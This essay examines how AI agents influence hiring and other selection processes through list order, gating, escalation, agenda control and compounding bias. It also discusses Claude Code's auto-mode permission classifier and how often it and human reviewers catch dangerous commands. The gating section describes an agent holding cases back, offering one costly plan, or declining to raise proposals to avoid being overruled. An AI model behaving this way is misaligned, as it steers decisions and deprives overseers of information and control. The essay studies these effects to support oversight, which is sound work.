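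*Advertising to Agents* (2026) examined how agents choose software tools from short descriptions. When two listings were identical, two small OpenAI models chose the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. With two neutral listings, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked it in 21%. A company that switches models could therefore change which supplier benefits from the same list.

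Long lists tend to make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave language models up to 160 options and found that their answers clustered more towards the front as the list grew, especially in smaller models. The researchers also reversed the options' numbers without moving the options. The models still favoured the front, so they were responding to position rather than to low numbers.

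Some agents have to open listings one by one, as a person would, so position can affect which listings they open as well as which they choose. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents opened more listings than people did. They were less likely to open listings further down, though this drop was smaller than in people, and least likely to open those in the middle. After the agents had opened listings, position affected their choices mainly when they were set to use little reasoning. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one.

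People may be more sensitive to order than agents in some settings. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a test in which language models and people chose from options listed in random order. Most models spread their choices almost evenly across the positions, while people showed a stronger bias toward certain positions. If that result carried over to hiring, replacing the manager with an agent at the last step could make the order of the list matter less.

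### When order matters little

Order has the least effect when one option is clearly better. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models as judges of other models' answers. Over more than 150,000 evaluations, position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. In *Advertising to Agents*, the smallest OpenAI model favoured the first of two identical tools by 72 points, but the gap fell to zero when one tool had a stated limit that made it unable to do the job.

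Recruitment tests gave similar results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave models five candidates, one of whom met all three criteria for a job while the others met two. They then moved one of the weaker candidates to first or last place. They ran the same test with products and research papers. Across the three tasks, moving the weaker option changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by at most 3.5 percentage points, and at least 92% of choices stayed the same.

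Other irrelevant details mattered far more than order in that study. Adding an invented recommendation from a chief executive to a weaker candidate's résumé cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 42 points. An employer worried about an agent's judgement should probably check for effects like this before checking the order of a five-person list.

Two tests of GPT-5.4 show that the effect of order depends on the options being compared. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* gave models a choice between a cheaper three-star hotel and a more expensive four-star one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel in both orders. In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) published in April, models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compared them again in the opposite order. The median model reversed its verdict in 45% of the decisive cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%.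 Stronger models have come out since, so these exact rates may be out of date.

A short list helps because the chooser is more likely to read all of it. If she does, every *e*ᵢ in the examination model is 1 and position has no effect. A manager can read ten files in half an hour, and if she does so before forming an opinion, much of the advantage of first place should disappear. But reading everything doesn't always remove the effect of order. The models in the story benchmark received both versions in full, and their choices still changed when the order changed.

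Good screening can make order matter more. The original 1,000 applicants differ widely, and no reasonable person would hire an unqualified one because their file came first. But the top ten on a well-made shortlist may be almost equally suitable, so the small advantage of being listed earlier can decide who is hired.

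## Gating: who decides what moves forward and when a person is asked

The manager can compare applicants only after their files reach her, and the agent controls when that happens. It can hold a file back, ask for more information before the file proceeds, or pass it to a person.

An applicant whose file is held back can miss out on the job, as the people in Thursday's batch did, but the delay does no harm if the manager waits for a closing date and then reads every file.

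Asking for more information shifts work to the applicant. Suppose the agent can't verify the qualifications of 60 people and asks each for a certificate. If 45 reply, the other 15 drop out, although nobody judged them unsuitable. Asking is often fairer than guessing, but the agent has to choose whom to ask. If it asks for proof of foreign qualifications more readily than domestic ones, most of the 15 will be people who trained abroad.

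Escalation means passing a decision to a person instead of letting the agent settle it. A sensible rule is to escalate when

*p* · *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent's own choice would be wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of interrupting someone. If a wrong rejection costs the company $200 and a question takes $5 of the manager's time, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 2.5%. But the agent estimates *p* itself. If it is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar university, it will put *p* near zero and won't ask, so the rule fails in the cases where the manager could help most.

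### Who classifies an action as important

A company might try to avoid these problems by requiring a human to approve every important action, but that doesn't settle who decides which actions are important. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, and the manager would consider 20 of them important if she saw them all. If the agent marks only 12 of the 20, she can review those 12 carefully and never learn about the other eight. The company's records will still show that a person approved every action marked important.

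In most systems, the model doesn't decide alone what moves forward and when a person is asked. Zhu and Cai place approval gates in the software around the model, so the people who configure that software help decide what reaches a person. They also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The manager will press it only if she knows something needs stopping.

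### One plan or nothing

When a case does reach the manager, she may be able to answer only yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this gives to whoever writes the proposal. In the local referendums they had in mind, such as votes on school budgets, an official called the "setter" proposes an amount of spending. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a status quo that the setter doesn't control.

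Suppose there is a single decider, the status quo is 0, her ideal is 50, and she prefers whatever is closer to her ideal. Refusing leaves her 50 away from it, so she accepts anything up to 100. (At exactly 100 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) A setter who wants to spend as much as possible proposes 100 and gets it. For any status quo *q* below 50, the most she will accept is 100 − *q*.

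Now suppose the manager asks an agent to plan a recruitment campaign. The agent's instructions are to attract as many applicants as possible, so it favours a bigger campaign. It offers one plan, for $100,000. She would rather spend $50,000, but without a campaign nobody will apply, so she approves. The agent didn't scheme or deceive her, but she spent twice what she wanted because its objective differed slightly from hers and it offered only one plan.

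The agent's power depends heavily on what else the manager can do:

| What the manager can do | Most the agent can get |
|---|---|
| Accept or refuse, with a fallback of 0 | 100 |
| Accept or refuse, with a fallback of 30 | 70 |
| Choose between the agent's plan and someone else's plan for 60 | 60 |
| Amend the plan freely | 50 |

Romer and Rosenthal call the result in the second row paradoxical. Most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because a better fallback makes it easier to refuse the setter's proposal. In the same way, if the agent may spend $30,000 without permission, the manager no longer has to choose between an expensive campaign and none, and the most she will approve falls to $70,000. If the agent presents its plan an hour before a deadline, the plan is harder to refuse because refusing means missing the deadline.

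A second proposal helps most if it comes from someone else. An agent asked for two plans could offer one for $100,000 and another for $120,000, and the manager would still choose the first. Extra rounds of proposals may not help a group either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one setter makes a series of proposals, adapting each to whatever the earlier votes left in place. The setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, provided that policies can vary in enough ways. An agent might be able to steer a hiring committee this way if the committee approves its plans one after another, but it could not do this to a single manager with consistent preferences, because she would never swap a plan for one she liked less.

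The model probably overstates the power of most AI agents, partly because it assumes that the setter knows exactly what the decider wants. If the agent knows only that her ideal is between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely, she is as likely to refuse a request for 100 as to accept it. The agent does best on average by asking for 80, which she will accept wherever her ideal lies.

Rejecting an agent's plan also usually takes little effort. Romer and Rosenthal's voters can't wait for a better offer, because nobody else makes one, but a manager can reject a plan, explain what she dislikes and have another in a minute. The Claude Code users who rejected 39% of the agent's plans could do much the same. Romer and Rosenthal's model fits better when time is short, or when the manager doesn't know that a $50,000 version is possible.

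### Keeping the gate closed

The right to amend protects the manager only if a proposal reaches her, and it can give an agent a reason not to make one. The economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this problem in legislatures in 1983. A committee that controls whether a bill reaches the full chamber has to consider what the chamber will do with it. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, call the danger getting "rolled", meaning that the chamber amends the bill until the committee is worse off than if it had done nothing.

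Suppose current spending is 30, the manager's ideal is still 50, and the agent's instructions to save money give it an ideal of 35. Both would prefer 38 to 30. But if the agent raises the subject, the manager will set spending at 50, which is 15 away from the agent's ideal, while 30 is only 5 away. An agent that foresees this does best not to raise it. Spending then stays at 30, and the manager can't use her right to amend because she receives no proposal.

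Shepsle and Weingast object that this kind of gatekeeping can't explain why committees in the US Congress are so powerful. It mostly lets a committee block bills, since the committee loses control of a bill once it releases it. A majority can also force a bill out of committee, for example with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures in the House of Representatives. Shepsle and Weingast instead attribute the committees' power to a later stage. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, members of the same committees usually negotiate the final text and can refuse to agree.

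The objection seems weaker for AI agents, although the comparison is an inference from legislatures. Members of Congress know which bills a committee is sitting on, but a manager may not know that a held case exists, so she can't demand to see it. An agent may have no strategic reason to hold cases back, but a badly chosen rule can make it do so. If a company tells its agent never to forward requests that exceed the budget, the manager won't find out that the budget is too small.

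### How coding agents decide when to ask

Some of the best-documented gates are in coding agents, because these agents can delete files or publish private data, so their developers have had to decide which actions need permission. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the system that has since replaced most of those requests. The system combines fixed lists, user settings and a classifier, which is a language model that takes the place of the human approver.

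A fixed list lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and users can add rules for actions they always want to allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review and undo them. The classifier checks everything else against more than 20 default rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data to outsiders. Users can change these rules.

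The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, adding the second pass raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

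In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

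Anthropic bases its case for this change on how people responded to the prompts. Users approved 97% of them, up from 93% in the company's earlier figures, but that rate covers only the prompts that still appeared, and many users had stopped them from appearing. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

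Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Only six testers stopped a command that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

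This was a company testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. But the gap is so large that careful users would have to behave very differently to close it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

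None of these tests shows that the gate catches everything a user would consider important. The experiment used commands that almost anyone would call dangerous, and the rules mainly cover actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. If the hiring agent worked under the same rules, emailing applicants' files to an outside address would probably trigger a check, but writing a shortlist that left out 950 people would not, because it would be an ordinary edit to a file in the project folder.

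The question now extends beyond programming, because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for subscribers on several plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems, so someone again has to decide which changes are high-stakes.

### How the UK sorted visa applications

Governments sort cases in a similar way, often with much simpler software. In 2015 the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, introduced a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green for risk. Its data included nationality, and a ministerial authorisation let officials examine some nationalities more closely. Officials still made every decision. Neal (2023) recounts in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the borders inspectorate had warned in 2017 that the tool might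 become "a de facto decision-making tool", because officials could look for evidence that confirmed its rating.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove brought a legal challenge in 2020, arguing that the tool discriminated by race and reinforced its own ratings. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the claimants' barristers, describes the alleged loop, in which applicants with "suspect" nationalities were refused more often and officials used the refusals to justify keeping those nationalities on the list.

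Such a loop can arise even if every official judges each file fairly. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two countries contain a serious problem. A thorough check finds 80% of these problems and a light check finds 40%. If officials check one country's applications thoroughly and the other's lightly, they will refuse 8% of the first and 4% of the second. The higher refusal rate then appears to justify the extra checks, although serious problems are equally common in both groups. An applicant whose file contains a problem is twice as likely to be refused if the sorting step assigns it a thorough check rather than a light one.

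The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled on it. Its interim replacement gave applicants credit for four things:

- travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries, in the last five years;
- a trip costing no more than 10% of their stated annual income;
- two years of employment, their own or their sponsor's;
- a planned stay of less than a month.

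People who met at least three went to a junior official as "non-complex" cases, and the rest went to a more senior one. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reported that nationality would play no part. Neal records that it returned in October 2021, when a new version brought back a list of nationalities that officials could examine more rigorously. That version also set out when officials should make extra checks, such as verifying documents, requesting further evidence or interviewing the applicant. A month later the Home Office partly automated the sorting and renamed the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution.

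Neal found that the new system seemed to comply with equality law and identify complex cases accurately, and that officials generally decided applications on their merits. He also found that complex cases took longer and that some staff had adopted sorting and checking practices outside the official policy. His assessment was much more favorable than the one the streaming tool received. His findings also show that sorting still affects who reads an application and how long the applicant waits, even when the final decision is sound.

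Neither the old tool nor its replacement uses AI, according to the minister's answer in Malhotra's *Visas* (2024), so any lesson for AI agents is by analogy. *An inspection of overstayers*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, notes that the Home Office maintains the replacement is not a decision-making tool. That is formally correct, since an official still decides each case. In April 2025 the department extended the same kind of sorting to family reunion applications, under its guidance *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

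## How small effects compound across the stages of one process

Screening, ordering and gating usually happen one after another, so a slight disadvantage at each stage can build up into a large one, even when every stage looks acceptable by itself. Compounding is this build-up of effects across the stages of one selection process.

### The product rule

Suppose applicants from two groups, A and B, have to pass several stages. A person's chance of getting through all of them is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second having reached it, and so on. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two groups' pass rates at stage *i*, each measured among the people who reached that stage. Group B's chance of final selection, relative to group A's, is then

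(*b*₁ · *b*₂ · … · *b*ₙ) / (*a*₁ · *a*₂ · … · *a*ₙ) = *r*₁ · *r*₂ · … · *r*ₙ,

where *r*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ is the relative pass rate at stage *i*. This is plain arithmetic, so it holds whether people or AI agents run the stages, and it doesn't require the stages to be independent.

If each of five stages passes 50% of group A and 45% of group B, group B's pass rate is 0.9 times group A's at each stage. Its chance of final selection is therefore 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, times group A's. The table applies these rates to 1,000 applicants from each group.

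| After stage | Left from group A | Left from group B | Relative chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 250 | 203 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 125 | 91 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 63 | 41 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 31 | 18 | 0.59 |

The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags a selection step when one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. Every stage here satisfies the rule, at 90%, but the process as a whole fails it from the third stage on. A later stage can also offset an earlier disparity, since a relative pass rate of 0.8 followed by one of 1.25 gives exactly 1. The US Supreme Court considered a roughly similar case in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

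Later stages are also harder to check because fewer people reach them. At the fifth stage, 31 of 63 people from group A pass and 18 of 41 from group B. If group B had passed at the same rate as group A, about two more of its members would have got through, a difference too small for a statistical test to distinguish from chance.

### Fair stages and an unfair whole

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of the product rule for qualified applicants only. Suppose qualified minority applicants are at least 1 + ε times as likely as qualified majority applicants to get an interview and, once interviewed, at least 1 + δ times as likely to get the job. Over the whole process, they are then at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to be hired. The researchers were thinking of deliberate boosts, but a bias against the minority works the same way, with a negative ε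 or δ.

The proof requires both stages to be fair to the people who would be good at the job. Real processes often don't meet this condition, because a CV screen can only be fair to people with good CVs. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who has the skills for the job but has a bad CV because nobody showed them how to write one.

Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who could do the job well. In group A, 80 of them have CVs that meet the screen's standard, but in group B only 50 do. The screen passes 90% of the people in each group who meet its standard and rejects everyone else, which leaves 72 people from group A and 45 from group B. The interviewer then approves two-thirds of the remaining people from each group, or 48 and 30. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet a capable person from group B is 62.5% as likely to be approved as a capable person from group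 A.

Companies often test AI screeners by giving them the same CV under different names and checking that the score stays the same. An agent could pass this test every time and still produce the result above.

### Why small differences matter more when selection is strict

Many stages compare a score with a cut-off, and a small difference between groups' average scores matters more when the cut-off is high. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures spread. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) This gap is hard to notice in individual cases. If you drew one person from each group at random, the person from group B would score higher 44% of the time.

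| Share of group A above the cut-off | Share of group B above it | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 |

Because of the shape of the curve, most people who clear a low cut-off clear it easily, while most who clear a very high one only just make it. Lowering everyone's score slightly therefore removes few of the people who clear the low cut-off but a large share of those who clear the high one.

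Dividing one strict selection into stages can hide how much it disadvantages a group. Suppose the agent uses the same score at three stages, keeping half of group A, then a fifth of those people, then a tenth of those. Group B's pass rates at the three stages are 0.84, 0.82 and 0.83 times group A's. Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but group B's chance of passing all three is only 0.58 times group A's.

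### How one stage changes the pool for the next

The statistician William Cochran worked out much of the theory of multi-stage selection in 1951. Plant breeders, for example, face the problem when they test new varieties over several seasons and drop the worst each time. If scores and true suitability both follow bell curves, the people selected are on average more suitable than the original pool by

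ρ · *i* standard deviations,

where ρ is the correlation between score and suitability, and *i* is how far the average score of the selected people lies above the average of the pool. When an agent keeps the top 5%, *i* is about 2.06. At a correlation of 0.7, the average person on the shortlist is therefore about 1.4 standard deviations more suitable than the average applicant.

Selection also makes the score less informative, so a score that worked well for cutting 1,000 applicants to 50 is a poor guide to which of the 50 is best. Everyone on the shortlist scored highly, so their scores vary much less than those of the original pool, but their true suitability still varies a lot. In this example, the correlation between score and suitability falls from 0.7 among all applicants to about 0.34 among those on the shortlist.

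The old score can still be useful. In Cochran's theory, the best rule for a second stage combines the earlier measurement with the new one, weighting each according to how well it predicts the outcome. But a second stage can't add anything if it only rereads the first score.

### Simulations of promotion

The best-known demonstration of compounding is a 1996 computer simulation of office careers by the psychologists Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich. They modelled a company with eight levels, from 500 jobs at the bottom to 10 at the top, and equal numbers of men and women at every level to start with. Each employee had a performance score drawn from a bell curve, and men had a small bonus added to their scores. As people left at random, the highest scorers from the level below replaced them, and new recruits of both sexes filled the gaps at the bottom.

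Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs when the bonus was large enough for sex to explain 1% of the variation in scores, and 29% when it explained 5%. Explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between men's and women's average scores, the same as in the table above.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*. They found that the effect takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to appear. It also requires a constant difference between men's and women's average ratings, with the same spread within each group, and people leaving at random at a low, steady rate. The effect was smaller when leaving depended more strongly on performance.

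These conditions make the simulation a weaker guide to real companies than its fame suggests. A month-long hiring process is far shorter than the decades of promotions in the simulation. The condition about constant differences may fit an AI agent better than it fits people, though this is an inference. Managers have different prejudices and change jobs, while a company that uses one version of a model applies the same preferences to every case until it replaces the model.

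Meldgin and colleagues also found that differences in the spread of ratings can often have larger cumulative effects than differences in the average. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but group B's spread is 10% narrower, both groups pass at the same rate when the cut-off passes half of group A. When the cut-off passes only 1% of group A, group B's pass rate is 0.49 times group A's. An agent could cause this without any dislike of group B. If it gives cautious, middling scores to applicants from unfamiliar universities, few of them will reach the top of its list, and comparing average scores won't reveal the problem.

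The number of stages also matters. Two of the original researchers co-wrote a follow-up, *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which compared simulated companies of different sizes. One set of runs combined a 5% bias with random one-year career delays for women, though the delays added little to the effect of the bias. In these runs, women held 6% of chief executive posts in a company with seven levels and 27,531 managers, but 16% in one with five levels and 757 managers. Robison-Cox and colleagues attribute the higher share in the smaller company to fewer competitions between the bottom and the top and to smaller pools of candidates. They also tested other explanations for the shortage of women at the top, such as higher attrition and hiring from outside, and found that biased evaluation had the strongest effect.

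Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, replaced the general bonus with six specific biases that earlier studies had found. Women in their simulation get less credit for successes and more blame for failures, both alone and in mixed teams. Some lose further credit when they complain about unfairness. Women also need 20% more successes than men to receive a "stretch" project, which counts three times as much as an ordinary one. The company has the same eight levels as the 1996 model, and 15% of employees leave at random before each round of promotions. With all six biases, men end up with 84% of the top jobs.

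Small biases that applied often did the most to shape the company as a whole. The rule about stretch projects could transform a career, but it affected too few people to change every level.

In the model, a small bias can outweigh luck if it is repeated often enough. Each project has an even chance of success. A success adds about 10 points to an employee's standing and a failure subtracts about 10. Whether a project succeeds or fails, a woman ends up 0.3 points worse off than a man. After 24 projects, the interval between promotions, she is about 7 points behind, while luck typically moves anyone's total by about 49 points. After 480 projects, she is 144 points behind, while luck typically moves a total by about 220. The gap caused by bias grows in proportion to the number of projects, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad results partly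 cancel out. The same arithmetic should apply to an AI agent that makes hundreds of small judgements about a case.

Women who reached the top of the simulated company had better records than the men at that level, because they had needed more successes to get there. Real companies are more complicated than the simulation, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these biases is hard to know and varies between organisations.

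### What limits compounding

Effects compound less when the stages favour different groups. If five independent stages are each equally likely to disfavour group B by a factor of 0.9 or favour it by a factor of 1/0.9, the final ratio will be between 0.9 and 1.11 about 62% of the time. It will be as low as 0.59 in only about one in 32 processes.

This protects groups better than it protects individuals. If five stages make independent errors, a well-suited applicant with a 90% chance of passing each one has a 59% chance of passing them all, whichever group she belongs to. Independence helps her only if someone reviews the rejected applications.

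Fresh evidence is the second safeguard. Suppose the two groups are equally suitable, but the agent marks everyone in group B down by 0.2 standard deviations. It keeps the top 5% of group A, using a score whose correlation with suitability is 0.7, and a second stage then selects a fifth of the survivors from group A. The result depends on how the second stage judges people:

| Basis of the second stage | Group B's relative chance of passing both stages |
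|---|---|
| The same score with a higher cut-off | about 0.58 |
| New evidence of true suitability, with the same penalty for group B | about 0.56 |
| New evidence of true suitability, with no penalty | about 0.80 |

After the first stage the ratio is 0.65. Using the same score again lowers it further. Judging the remaining people fairly on new evidence raises it, because the people from group B who passed a harsher screen are on average more suitable than those who passed from group A. The ratio still doesn't return to 1, since the first stage has already removed some excellent people from group B.

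An auditor who looked only at the second stage could wrongly conclude that it favours group B. Even when the second stage is fair, it passes about 25% of the people who reach it from group B and 20% of those from group A.

An organisation can also deliberately correct for an earlier stage, where the law allows it. If group B's relative chance has fallen to 0.81 after two stages, a relative pass rate of 1.23 at the third would bring it back to about 1. Bower and colleagues give the example of a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally likely to be qualified, that interviews 20 people and hires two. Without adjustment, it would hire 0.2 minority applicants on average. Tripling their relative chance of either getting an interview or being hired after one raises that average to 0.5. If the company triples their relative chance at one stage and cuts it to a third at the other,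 the average is 0.2 again.

Correcting early differs in practice from correcting late, though the averages don't show it. If the first stage interviews only one or two people from the minority, the second stage can hire no one else from that group. For this reason, Bower and colleagues stress getting the first stage right. Requiring this at every stage has its own drawbacks, which depend on how strict the requirement is.

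### Using the same model at several stages

An employer can now easily give every stage of hiring to a language model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial AI tools for the whole process, from writing job descriptions and finding candidates to screening CVs, analysing video interviews and predicting who will stay. Several of these tools may use the same underlying model, even if they come from different vendors.

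If the stages use the same model, they are likely to favor the same applicants. The smallest advantage that Xu and colleagues measured for a screening model's own writing was 23%. At that level, an applicant who wrote her own summary would pass at about 0.81 times the rate of one whose summary the model wrote, just above the four-fifths threshold. If the same preference applied to her written answers at the next stage and her work sample at the one after, her relative chance of passing all three would fall to 0.54. Xu and colleagues measured only one stage, so the 0.54 figure is hypothetical.

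A second problem is that the same model makes a poor second reader. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers make the same mistake:

*p*₁ · *p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is now the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first part remains. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both miss 0.5% of cases. If the better checker's errors were all among the other's, they would both miss 5%.

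In the hiring example, the screen wrongly rejected four of the 20 well-suited applicants, an error rate of 20%. Suppose a second model with the same error rate rereads the rejected files. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will recover an average of 3.2 of the four. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, it will recover an average of 2.4. If it makes exactly the same errors, it will recover none, and the second reading will seem to confirm the first.

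Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of open models judging whether claims were true. Other tests suggest that shared errors are common even between models from different companies:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers.
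- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.
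- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while typical figures for human forecasters are between 0.1 and 0.3.

These tests use different measures, and most of them concern questions with a definite answer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, one model's differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the other's. Some of that correlation probably comes from the human ratings, because if a person rated a résumé oddly, every model would seem to make the same error.

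Using different models at different stages is meant to keep one model's quirks from running through every step, but the benefit may be small. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) takes this approach in a system for auditing hiring software. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. How accurate each model was mattered about as much as how different the two were.

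A second model gets little new evidence if it reads only what the first model wrote, even if the two models are different. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different race or gender. Each summary contained three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the assessments sometimes changed with the name, and those changes affected the hiring judgements of a model that read the summaries. The changes did not consistently favour any group. The harm was that the same person might do better or worse because of a name, which a comparison of groups' pass rates could miss completely.

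When employers use models that share errors, the same applicant can also be rejected by one employer after another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them were surely unsuitable for the job, so the figure overstates the harm. In a fuller simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, the firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but the firms gained more from their accuracy than they lost from the shared errors.

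People's errors aren't fully independent either. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A manager who interviews applicants before seeing the agent's scores may therefore add more independent judgment than another model would.

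## How advantage and authority grow over repeated rounds

Most organisations run the same selection process many times, and the results of one round can affect the next. Suppose the company in the hiring example recruits every few months. Applicants who resemble earlier hires may get in more easily, because the agent has a record of similar people doing well. The agent may also end up deciding more, because a manager who liked its last five shortlists has less reason to check the sixth.

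In the first case the options gain an advantage, and in the second the agent gains authority. Either can happen without the other. A manager can come to trust a fixed scoring rule, and an agent that learns from its own choices can favour the same universities more each year even if nobody trusts it more. The classic research is about how people, songs and scientists gain advantage, so applying it to an agent's authority is an inference that still needs testing.

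### Cumulative advantage

Cumulative advantage is a process in which being ahead raises the chance of further gains. The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), where he argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he added that early advantages in training, position and resources bring further advantages, so gaps widen until some opposing process slows their growth.

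One of his examples is a pair of papers that the geneticists Lewontin and Hubby published back to back. They had done the work together and alternated the order of their names. Lewontin was already much better known in the field, and the paper with his name first received about 525 citations, while the other received about 310. Name order may not explain the whole difference, since one paper described a method and the other reported its results.

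Sociologists use the term "cumulative advantage" for at least two different processes. In the strict version, what you already have determines how fast you gain more, as with compound interest. If two suppliers have ratings of 100 and 110, and both ratings grow by 10% a round, the gap between them grows from 10 points to about 26 after ten rounds. In the looser version, a fixed characteristic such as sex or class keeps affecting the outcome, as in the simulated company where every project left women slightly worse off than men. Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab found signs of both in American college careers. Students' early choices affected their later paths, and bad early choices harmed disadvantaged students more.

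If an agent marks down one group in every round, a company can stop the gap from growing by removing the penalty. But if the gap in each round widens the gap in the next, it can keep growing after the original cause is gone.

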